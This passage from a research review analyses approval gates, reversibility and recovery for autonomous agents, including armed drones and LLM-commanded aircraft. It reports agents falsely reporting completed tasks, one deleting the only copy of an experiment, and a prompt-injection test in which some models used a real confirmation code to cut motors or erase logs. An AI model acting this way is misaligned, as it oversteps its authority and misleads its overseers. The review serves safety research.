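The gate is most useful when the error probability is just under 5%, where releasing and going home are about equally good. If the drone is nearly certain of its target, there are few errors for the gate to catch, and if it is very uncertain, even this gate lets too many through.

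The rule also shows when to stop adding checks. After the first gate, 0.3% of missions still have a wrong target. A second gate that caught 90% of those would be worth only 0.054, a tenth as much as the first. It would probably catch fewer, because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

All three numbers on the right-hand side can be disputed. The loss of 20 is a moral and political judgment. If the loss were 200, an unchecked release would be worth −5.03 and a checked one 0.37. The gate is worth 0.18 instead of 0.54 if it catches only 30% of the errors that earlier steps have missed. The error probability is the most dangerous input if it comes from the agent itself. An agent in a contaminated state may be 97% confident when targets like this one are right only 90% of the time. It would then calculate that an unchecked release is worth 0.37, when the true value is −1.10.

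### When not acting is also final

The argument for waiting assumes that a decision to wait can be reversed later, which is often false in combat. A ship that holds its fire while a missile approaches may not get another chance to shoot. A drone about to lose its radio link may also lose its target if it waits. In such cases acting and waiting are both final, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting.

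The rule can handle these cases if the harm from delay includes everything that might be lost in the meantime. Suppose a ship's radar shows a fast object that is a missile with probability 0.97 and an airliner with probability 0.03. Shooting down an airliner would do 20 units of harm, and a missile that gets through would do 50. A check would again catch 90% of errors, but it would take ten seconds and lower the chance of stopping a real missile by five percentage points. The delay would add 0.97 × 0.05 × 50, or about 2.4, units of expected harm, and the check would prevent only 0.03 × 0.9 × 20, or 0.54, so the ship should fire without checking.

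The answer changes if the crew is less sure the object is a missile. At even odds, the check prevents 9 units of expected harm (0.9 × 0.5 × 20) and the delay adds only 1.25, so the crew should check even though a missile may be on its way. With these numbers, checking is better when the chance that the object is an airliner exceeds about 12%. A short deadline therefore justifies firing without a check only if the chance of error is also low.

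Errors in the other direction matter far more here than in the first example. If the check mistook one missile in fifty for an airliner, at odds of 97 to 3, this alone would add 0.97 to the expected loss, more than the whole benefit of checking.

For the drone about to lose its link, using the gate is still better than skipping it unless the link has more than a 59% chance of failing during the check. The check prevents 0.54 of harm, while a failed link loses a strike that would have been worth 0.91 on average, and 0.54 divided by 0.91 is 0.59. How much the deadline matters depends on what the target will do if nobody stops it. If the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, a right strike might be worth 10 instead of 1. The check would still prevent only 0.54 of harm, but a failed link would lose 9.64, so a 6% chance of losing the link would be enough to justify releasing at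 once.

Before the mission starts, a designer can often reduce the harm that waiting would cause. The drone can be designed to start identifying its target earlier, while the link is still good, or to run a fast automatic check that needs no link. If its weapon can be called off in flight, the check can run after launch, and the delay does almost no harm as long as the answer arrives while the weapon can still be called off. If there is no time to check in an emergency, an earlier design decision may be the reason.

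### Why trial and error fails where there are traps

So far, the agent could learn before it acted. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers measure its performance by its regret, the reward it has lost compared with the best possible policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation). A good learner makes mistakes early on, but its average regret per step goes to zero over time.

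*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why an agent that starts with no information can't be sure of avoiding a permanent mistake. The agent can take action *a* or action *b*. In one world, *a* earns a reward of 1 every time, while *b* leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. At the start, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so it has to choose with the same probabilities in both. If it picks *a* 60% of the time, it falls into the trap 40% of the time in the first world and 60% in the second. No algorithm can get both figures below 50%, because they always add up to 100%.

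Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps (mistakes the agent cannot recover from), or that the agent is reset to its starting point after each attempt. Such resets are possible in a flight simulator but not after a real crash, and a simulator helps only with the traps its programmers included. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

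An agent built on a language model starts with some knowledge, because its training data includes a great deal about aircraft and crashes. The two-world example is therefore a worst case for it. But only prior knowledge can solve the problem in that example, and the model's general training may not cover the particular hazard it faces, such as a landing pad that looks firm but isn't.

### What an agent can learn by asking

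Kosoy's solution is to add an adviser. In each round, the agent either acts itself or watches the adviser act in its place. It keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The agent takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise it delegates. This way, it can learn which actions are safe without trying the unsafe ones.

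Kosoy proved that as this agent plans further ahead, its average regret goes to zero and it delegates to the adviser in a shrinking share of rounds. If the planning horizon is sixteen times as long, the bound on average regret halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles. The proof requires that the adviser never enters a trap and has some chance of taking the best action in every situation. If the adviser sometimes enters traps, the agent will count those actions as safe. If the adviser never takes the best action, the agent may never learn that this action is safe. The set of possible situations must also be finite and include the true world.

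*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the list of hypotheses and counts only catastrophes, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The payoff equals one minus the hazard, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never sees these chances and can learn only by asking a mentor, who answers with the action the mentor would take.

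Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalization. Their first theorem is that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps has a worst-case regret that goes to 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides all possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent can't ask about every section, so it has to guess in the rest.

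Small risks add up in this proof. If there are a million steps and about 32,000 sections, and the agent asks about hardly any of them, even the worst wrong guess carries a risk of only about 1 in 63,000. But half of the guesses are wrong, so the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 2%.

The second theorem is positive, but it further assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for a program to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Under this condition, the algorithm's total risk beyond the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks the mentor. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and occasionally asks at random to find out which match the mentor's. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the proposed action. The random questions keep mistakes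 rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep the remaining mistakes from being very dangerous.

Without some assumption like local generalization, the guarantee is impossible even for simple classes of policies. Local generalization is also the hardest assumption to meet in target recognition. An ambulance and an army truck built on the same chassis may differ by a few pixels from above but require opposite actions. The assumption can still hold if the agent's measure of similarity puts the two vehicles far apart, but then finding that measure is most of the difficulty.

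The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, so the mentor does not have to be perfect, but an agent with a careless mentor is guaranteed only to be about as careful as that mentor. The researchers suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is almost always safe. The mentor must also be reachable whenever the agent needs to ask, which nobody can guarantee over a radio link that an enemy is jamming. The theorem accounts for the number of questions but not for the time spent waiting for answers, so the delay rule is still needed to decide whether a particular question is worth asking.

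A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since a drone can avoid crashing by never taking off. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds with irreversible steps and infinitely many situations. The agent's average reward approaches its mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser, but it relies on there being a finite number of situations, whereas a real vehicle never meets exactly the same situation twice.

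The guarantee takes effect slowly. Plaut and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of values needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent would ask in about 3% of a million steps if n were 1 and in about 53% if n were 10. A camera image takes far more than ten values to describe. These are upper bounds, and a real agent might ask much less often, but the theorem does not guarantee that it could do so safely.

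### Estimating reversibility before acting

In both methods, the agent asks for help because it can't tell whether an action is safe. Alternatively, it could estimate which actions it can undo. As Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains, this normally requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which a learning agent usually lacks.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses the order of events to identify irreversible changes. The method trains a program on pairs of observations from past runs to predict which came first. The order is hard to guess if a vase is sometimes on the left of a table and sometimes on the right, but obvious if the vase is whole in one picture and broken in the other, because broken vases don't become whole. The method treats a change as irreversible when the program is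 confident about the order. One version penalises the learning agent for such changes, and another blocks the actions that lead to them and makes the agent choose again.

The blocking version worked well in simple simulations. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on grass and permanently spoiling it. It learned more slowly than an ordinary agent but spoiled no grass while learning. In another, a program that moved at random, except that irreversible actions were blocked, could balance a pole on a cart apparently indefinitely in a game of up to 50,000 steps. The best conventional learner managed 2,801 steps.

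In both cases, the later agents were safe because the estimator had learned from earlier runs, in which a program acting at random spoiled the grass or dropped the pole many times. For a drone, those examples would have to come from a simulator or from records of real crashes.

The estimates also depend on how the recorded agent behaved. If a drone always flies from its base to a certain waypoint and never back, the program may classify the flight as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that vary their behaviour, and they prove a bound for agents that take every available action with at least some minimum probability. The bound is weak for actions that take many steps to undo. In their example from the puzzle game Sokoban, the player needs at least 17 moves to put a box back. If the agent takes each action at least 10% of the time, an estimate would have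 to be below five in a billion billion for the bound to rule out such a recovery.

A drone's battery charge only goes down in flight, so a program that reads the gauge can put any two moments in order and may judge every action irreversible. That judgment is true in a sense, but it doesn't distinguish a short hover from a crash. A designer could hide the gauge, but the program would then miss the step that takes the drone beyond its return range.

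The designer must also choose how confident the program has to be before it blocks an action. If it blocks too readily, the agent may be unable to do its task, and if it blocks too rarely, irreversible actions get through. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using a single threshold for all situations, which needs retuning for each environment. It also objects that comparing only observations close together in time misses slower recoveries. The paper's own method estimates reversibility during learning and adds a rollback to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not after a real release.

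An estimate of reversibility is more useful for deciding which actions need approval than for deciding which to block. A drone that blocked every irreversible action would never release its weapon or commit to a landing, and even a perfect estimate could not distinguish a right strike from a wrong one, since both are irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to decide when a learning robot should call for a person, by checking whether the robot's current state looks irreversible. That works for a robot that someone can free and restart, but a drone would have to check the state its next action would lead to.

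## Experiments with software agents: which errors they recover from

The theory depends on three rates that have to be measured: how often an agent errs, how often it repairs its errors, and what share of the remaining errors a gate catches. Researchers have gathered evidence on all three from agents that write code, run commands on a computer and operate business services. These agents can't cause a collision, so their rates may not hold for a drone, but the experiments still help show which kinds of error persist and which remedies work.

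### Errors in steps that change something

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether all of an agent's actions contribute equally to failure. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Most of the agent's actions, such as looking up a booking, only gather information. The other 14–18% change a record, for example by cancelling the booking or paying a refund. The study compares the number of actions of each type in each run with the number in a successful reference run, then uses logistic regression to estimate how much each extra or missing action reduces the odds of success.

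| Model | Tasks | Cut in odds per extra or missing changing action | Cut in odds per extra or missing information-gathering action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |

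The paper's abstract swaps the two highest figures, giving 92% for airline tasks and 96% for retail, but its regression results support the order shown here. The figures are cuts in the odds of success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. A 96% cut lowers those odds to 0.16 to 1, or a 14% success rate, while a 19% cut lowers them to 3.24 to 1, or 76%.

Much of this gap follows from how τ-bench scores a run. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists it among the tests that grade an agent by the state of the simulated world. An extra refund changes that state, so an agent that issues one fails almost by definition, whereas an extra look-up leaves the state unchanged. The regression also considers only the number of changes, so it doesn't distinguish cancelling the wrong booking from cancelling the right one. It treats a missed cancellation the same as an extra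 one, although someone could still make the missed one later. The result is a good reason to concentrate checks on the few steps that change something, but it doesn't show which changes are irreversible.

### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs by agents built on a range of models. In 565 of them the agent repaired real software, and in 1,851 it carried out tasks by typing terminal commands, which the researchers call computer use. A step counts as wrong if the agent's decision was mistaken on the evidence it had at the time and led away from every route to a solution.

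The error rate also rises after a wrong step in computer use, from 5.3% to 58.1%, compared with 3.0% to 40.4% in software engineering. Part of the increase probably occurs because agents often make errors on hard tasks, not because one error causes the next.

Agents that made a mistake still solved the task in 30.5% of runs overall, 72% of software-engineering runs and 19% of computer-use runs. Software-engineering agents recovered more often even though they overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs. The researchers attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. A failing test exposes a programming error whether or not the agent suspects one, and a passing test confirms the repair. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistakes in only about one run in seven.

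The researchers call these recovery figures "directional" because they come from smaller samples than their main results. The two groups of runs also involved different tasks and models, so the computer-use tasks may simply have been harder. If the explanation is right, however, the recovery rate r in the three-state chain depends on both the agent and its environment, so a designer can't assume that a rate measured in one environment will hold in another.

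Feedback also has to change what the agent believes. Wang and colleagues traced the errors in their 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents answered questions and wrote programs. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these 19, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

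Even agents that recognised a problem often kept the belief that had caused it. They typically chose a different next action, and the same problem came back in another form. Resetting agents would therefore have been of limited use. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared.

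A language model, Claude, made all these judgments, and nobody has measured how well they agree with human ones. The only partial check comes from 88 runs in which people had already marked the step they considered decisive. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it in 59% of those runs. The figure of 35 is a favourable estimate for agents that act on the world, because none of the runs changed a system outside the test.

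*Beyond pass@1* compares kinds of task and suggests that the number of steps affects an agent's performance more than the time a person would need. It scores agents from 0 to 1, with credit for partly finished work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task that takes a person just as long.

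This difference also weakens the paper's claim that success declines faster than geometrically. For example, Mistral Nemo, a small model, completed 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones. The researchers expected 28.6%, the square of the short-task rate, which assumes that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones. But they had sorted the tasks by how long they take humans, up to five minutes for short tasks and five to thirty for medium ones. If the medium tasks had three or four times as many steps, a constant error rate would give a success rate of about 15% (0.535³) or 8% (0.535⁴), close to the observed 12.1%.

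The study also tested whether notes could remedy forgetting, by letting agents write notes that the program showed them at every later step. On long tasks, the notes lowered the score or left it unchanged for all ten models. The researchers suggest that keeping notes used up steps the agents needed for the task. Notes could also preserve a mistaken belief, but the study did not test this.

### When the agent doesn't know whether it has acted

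An agent can also cause an irreversible error by repeating a correct action because it doesn't know that the first attempt succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was a lost confirmation: the service carried out the agent's command, but the agent was never told. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Of the tasks they completed normally, they completed only 46.7% with the fault, because a duplicated effect counted as a failure.

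Simply resending the command caused the 53% duplicate rate mentioned earlier. Attaching a unique key to each command lowered the rate only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services recognised the keys, though duplicates disappeared with those three. For a simulated bank transfer, success after a lost confirmation rose from 65% to 100%. With five services that had no protection, resending produced a duplicate every time. Keys raised success by an average of 10.7 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 0 to 24) because the result depends so strongly on the service.

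Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. If the connection failed before the service had done anything, a retry was harmless. If it failed partway through a change with several parts, retries, keys and a local record of past commands all failed on the tasks tested. A drone could face the same problem if an order to drop two bombs were interrupted after the first.

These models are much weaker than current ones, and Li found that stronger models rarely repeat an action when its confirmation is lost. Li tested nine recent models over 25,930 runs in LIMBO, which simulates six services and records every effect. When instructed to act exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs after a lost confirmation, because they checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

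Checking whether a command had worked did not help when the command was still on its way. The strong models looked for its effect, found none and sent the command again, so both commands took effect in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a command twice, the models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs.

Li proves that better judgment can't solve the problem of late commands. Suppose an agent sends a command and hears nothing. The command may be lost or merely delayed, and until a delayed command takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the command is lost must resend it at some point, say after ten minutes. If the original was only delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, the agent will already have resent it, and the action will happen twice. An agent can avoid this only by giving up on some tasks, by knowing the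 longest possible delay and waiting that long before resending, or by using a service that recognises duplicates.

In LIMBO's hardest version, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than keys did. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, which cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first attempt without a key or changed the key when retrying.

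For a weapon, the release mechanism could also ignore any command more than two seconds old. If its clock matches the agent's, no command can take effect late, and the agent can work out how long to wait before checking whether the munition is still on board. A faulty sensor on the bomb rack could still make that check wrong.

An operator can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect. Inspecting the final result may not reveal the duplicate either. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a final state can look correct even after an extra irreversible action. *RetryBench* (2026) counts a retry as an error whenever the agent had no good reason to think it was safe, even if no duplicate followed. That is the better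 measure for a weapon, since an agent that resends a release command without good reason is dangerous even if the first command turns out to have been lost.

### Checks before a change

SABER is also the name of a safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built for steps that change something. Before each such step, a second model restates the proposed action in plain language for the customer to confirm. It also repeats the relevant rules to the agent and removes outdated material from the agent's record. The agent needs no confirmation to gather information, so confirmation requests interrupt the customer at about one turn in six.

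The researchers corrected errors and ambiguities in τ-bench before measuring the effect. On the corrected airline tasks, success rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. The safeguard removed 47% of Qwen3-Thinking's failures, 29% of Claude's and 15% of GPT-5's. The earlier mission calculation assumed gates that catch 90% of errors. These figures are not strictly comparable with that 90%, because some failures occur when the agent never proposes a necessary action, which no gate can catch. But they suggest that 90% is optimistic, especially for an agent that already makes few obvious mistakes.

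On the retail tasks, the gains were smaller for Qwen3-Thinking and GPT-5, and Claude did slightly worse with the safeguard than without it. For Qwen3-Thinking, the reminder alone and the confirmation alone each raised retail success from 66.9% to more than 80%, but the two together reached only 77.7%. The difference is three or four tasks out of 115, so it may be due to chance. Another limitation is that the customer was played by a language model, which answers every request immediately and, unlike a human operator, does not tire of being asked.

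A machine could also make the check. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six large models as judges of finished runs. In the software-engineering set, about half the runs had failed. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of those failures, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the successful runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the successful runs and missed 68% of the failures.

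In the weapon release described earlier, 3% of targets are wrong and a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good. Under the delay rule, a gate with GPT-5.5's rates would prevent 0.49 units of harm per mission but lose 0.53 units of good by rejecting right targets, so it would be worse than no gate. A gate with Claude's rates would prevent 0.19 units of harm and lose 0.16 units of good, which would leave room for almost no delay. The real rates could be better or worse, because recognising a target is a different task from judging a programming run. The judges also had an advantage over a gate because they could read what happened after the mistake.

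Designers must also know which actions need a gate. An audit of all the runs in the same study found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of which were irreversible. None was necessary for the task, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The test still scored the run as solved. A search for dangerous-looking commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

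Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling tools in advance. Their scheme is similar to Zhai and colleagues' but adds a class for effects that only a person or an outside process can reverse. They applied it to 536 tools that agents can call.

| Class | Can the effect be reversed? | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to reverse | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly, by the agent itself | Act, then notify | 31 |
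| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | No | Never act without approval | 115 |

The researchers estimated how often their system would pause to ask for approval, using 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, or before about 22% of actions. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded would have finished without an interruption. A simpler rule, asking before every change, would have led to 1,895 requests, so the system's finer classification of actions did not reduce the number of requests.

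In 29 of the recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action that an attacker had tricked the agent into taking. Their system would have paused before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. It would have caught the extra eleven only because it treats a request for a web page as a possible leak of information. Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut the number of times it asked in ordinary runs to 1,087, but would have caught only 9 of the 29.

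Waghmare and Sufi warn that nobody has independently validated their labels. Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, mostly by approving its suggestions in batches. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. They do not present this as a measure of accuracy, since the reviewer was an author and saw the suggestions first. But the disagreement suggests that the classes leave a lot of room for interpretation, for example about whether a change counts as irreversible once someone might have seen it.

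A label can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not. The same is true of flight commands, as in the earlier example of flying on for a minute, so a check has to account for the aircraft's current state.

### What carries over to vehicles

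Li's proof applies unchanged to a drone. It assumes only that commands can arrive late and that the agent can't detect them in transit, and both can happen over a radio link. A drone therefore also needs protection built into the system that receives the commands.

The measured rates transfer less well to vehicles, partly because the experimenters could reset everything. Every run in *Beyond pass@1* began with a fresh copy of the files. *Locating Hidden Failures* used resets to improve results, by training a small model called Scout to choose the best of several finished runs. On one set of terminal tasks, this raised the success rate to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a strong agent working alone. A drone can't bomb a target several times and keep the best attempt. It could draw up several plans before take-off and let another model choose among them, but that model would have to judge the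 plans without seeing how they turned out.

Pausing also carried no penalty. In LIMBO, an agent can consult a simulated operator who knows the true state of every disputed command and answers after 15 simulated minutes. A drone that can fly for 30 minutes on a full battery would use half its charge waiting for that answer.

The feedback available to an agent probably matters most to whether it recovers. In the twenty-step mission, an agent with a 2% error rate makes at least one mistake on the seventeen recoverable steps in 29% of missions. If it recovered in 72% of those cases, as the software-engineering agents did, the mission would succeed about 86% of the time. At the computer-use agents' recovery rate of 19%, it would succeed about 72% of the time. The three final steps fail equally often in both cases.

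In a single mission, a drone can get clear feedback about some errors but not others. If it flies to the wrong waypoint, its next position reading shows the error, much as a failing test shows a programming error, but no onboard instrument shows as clearly that it has picked the wrong target.

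## Tests with language models in charge of real and simulated vehicles

Several research teams have let language models command aircraft, mostly in simulators. Three of their systems differ widely in how much they let the model decide. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connected commercial chat models to the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and a later revision added more than a thousand trials. Lim, Khor and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, had small open models search for an object among obstacles. Uysal and colleagues built PEACE, which has a model write the whole flight plan in one pass.

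| System | What the model may command | What stands between it and the motors | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos Silva and Burke | 98 functions, from taking off to cutting the motors | Limits on height, speed and area, confirmation of dangerous functions, the autopilot | 1,037 scored, 27 of them with real aircraft | 914 passed, 123 failed |
| Lim and colleagues | Turn by up to 90°, or move up to 3 metres | A fixed command format and range, the autopilot | 240 simulated, plus real flights without a published count | 0–40% success, depending on the models |
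| Uysal and colleagues | A list of flight commands | Height limits, a geofence, the autopilot | 108 prompts, all simulated | No success rates |

None of these aircraft carried a weapon, so the irreversible actions in the tests are crashes, flights that can't get home, and a few commands that destroy something directly.

### From the model to the motors

In all three systems, the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and the model only chooses what the aircraft should do next. Ramos Silva and Burke put a program called DroneServer between the model and the autopilot. It refuses any command that exceeds its limits on height or speed or would take the aircraft across a geofence. This geofence is separate from the autopilot's own, which someone may have switched off.

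DroneServer also sorts its functions by how dangerous they are. The model can read data freely, but it needs confirmation to cut the motors, switch off the power or drive an actuator directly. When the model calls such a function, the server returns a short-lived code with a plain statement of the consequences, and the model has to repeat the call with the code. Some functions need confirmation only in certain situations. Disarming, which switches off the motors, needs it only in the air. This partly solves the problem with fixed labels described earlier.

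If the server stops receiving fresh data from the aircraft, it refuses commands to arm, take off or travel, but still accepts commands to hold position, return, land or make an emergency stop. The rule is meant to allow actions that reduce the aircraft's energy or bring it back. This is a sensible default, although landing immediately is also irreversible if the drone is over water.

Lim and colleagues gave their models much less freedom. After the drone took off automatically to about one metre, a vision model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the target was in view, and a language model then issued one turn or one forward or backward move. Each move could be up to three metres long, but an obstacle could be one metre from the target. A single command could therefore fly the drone into an obstacle before either model ran again, unless the flight software intervened. During real flights,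 a person stood ready to switch the drone to hovering and take over.

In PEACE, a separate program checks each movement against a permitted height range and a geofence around the take-off point. If a command would take the drone across the geofence, the program blocks it and notifies the planner, which can write a new plan. If the requested height is out of range, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Uysal and colleagues do not mention notifying the planner of this change, so the rest of the plan may depend on a height the drone never reached.

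### How often the missions succeeded

Ramos Silva and Burke tested their models on ten standard missions, such as flying to a point 60 metres away, flying a square, or finding the nearest hospital on a map service and flying there. In the main campaign, eleven model configurations attempted each of eight missions five times on each simulated autopilot. On the six ordinary missions, the success rate ranged from 76% to 100% with ArduPilot and from 60% to 100% with PX4, depending on the model. A fixed script without a model passed every mission it could run.

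The models did worse on longer missions. They completed 37 of 51 hospital flights but only 3 of 9 long surveys that they supervised themselves. When the server supervised a survey instead, the aircraft flew for 37.8 minutes and completed its route, although the script that had started the flight was absent for four of those minutes. No model took part in that flight, but it is still a good argument for leaving supervision to the server once a route is fixed.

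These rates make the agents look slightly better than they were. The researchers changed four rules or settings after some trials had taken place, and every change made passing easier. They also excluded ten trials in which the agent reached a limit on turns, time or money while the aircraft was still flying. Counting all ten as failures would raise the overall failure rate only from 11.9% to 12.7%. But such cases would be serious with a real drone, because the drone would have to rely on its autopilot to land safely.

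The models in the study by Lim and colleagues did much worse. Going by the published percentages, 59 of 240 simulated searches succeeded, and the best pair of models succeeded in 8 of 20. Three of the four language models always produced a valid command, meaning one with the right form and size, yet no pair that included them succeeded more than 40% of the time. The vision models' scores of 97% to 100% measure how often they answered "yes" or "no", not how often the answer was right. The language models had only three to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence about current large models. With any model, though, a command can pass a check on its form and still be wrong.

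### Errors that the aircraft did not report

The largest group of failures in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials came from the model misinterpreting the word "success". The function for flying to a point returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted the command. In 20 trials, the model took this to mean that the aircraft had arrived and issued the next command while it was still on its way, although the function's description instructed it to check for arrival. In all 20, the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. In another 16 trials, the server accepted a route but the aircraft never flew all of it. The server still reported completion in many of these trials, and in 10 of them the model passed the false report on.

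The models claimed success in 62 of the 123 failures. In 30 of those 62, the server had supplied the false message, and the researchers accept the blame for these. The models never claimed success in the 18 failures where the error was plainly visible to them. Like the software experiments, these trials with simulated aircraft suggest that agents depend on feedback to notice mistakes.

When at least one command failed or was rejected by the server or autopilot during an ordinary mission, the models still completed the mission in 69% of cases with ArduPilot (46 of 67) and 53% with PX4 (39 of 74). This recovery rate was 100% for four models with ArduPilot and zero for both configurations of Grok 4.20. If an agent with a 2% error rate recovered this often after mistakes on the recoverable steps of the twenty-step mission, the mission would succeed about 86% of the time at the overall ArduPilot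 rate and 81% at the PX4 rate.

Those two figures are too optimistic for a mission with a target. The recovery rates cover only trials in which the model received a message that a command had failed, and it would receive no such message after picking the wrong target.

Models also kept time badly, which matters near a commitment point. In 110 simulated flights, the prompt asked for a hover of about ten seconds. Only 26 hovers lasted between eight and twelve seconds. The shortest of all the hovers lasted 1.1 seconds and the longest 26.7. The models had no clock, so they could pass time only by making further calls. In nine cases, a model announced a ten-second wait and ended it in the same message.

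On the real aircraft, a model needed at least about 1.9 seconds with ArduPilot and 4.6 seconds with PX4 to decide on a command and have it carried out. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 28 metres in 1.9 seconds and 69 metres in 4.6 seconds. A model that had to call off an attack would therefore reach its commitment point well before a fast automatic check on board would. In one real flight, a model sent the correct command 0.67 seconds too late, after an aircraft in trouble had already landed by itself.

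### A gate that the model can open

Two of the ten missions tested the gates directly. The first was an order to fly the aircraft to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted area. In 110 simulated trials, the models declined 48 times and tried to obey 62 times. The server blocked all 62 attempts, and the aircraft never left the area.

The geofence compares coordinates with a fixed boundary, so it gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. The remaining risk comes from wrong input and faulty code, and repeating one easy case does little to test for either. Even if each attempt were an independent test, 62 successes would rule out only miss rates above 4.7% at 95% confidence.

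Ramos Silva and Burke found several such faults in their own software. Altitude can mean height above sea level or above the launch point, and on five occasions their code mixed up the two and turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. In another case, a software library was documented as returning the battery charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with ArduPilot it returned 77 for a charge of 77%, so a rule to turn back at 0.25 would never have taken effect. The researchers corrected for this, but an operator who had only checked that the rule existed would have had no protection against flying too far to return.

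The second test mission contained a forged message that claimed special authority and told the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server rejected the invented authorisation code and the climb every time. But some models then asked for a real confirmation code, received it and used it to cut the motors. In individual trials, they also switched off the aircraft's power or erased the logs.

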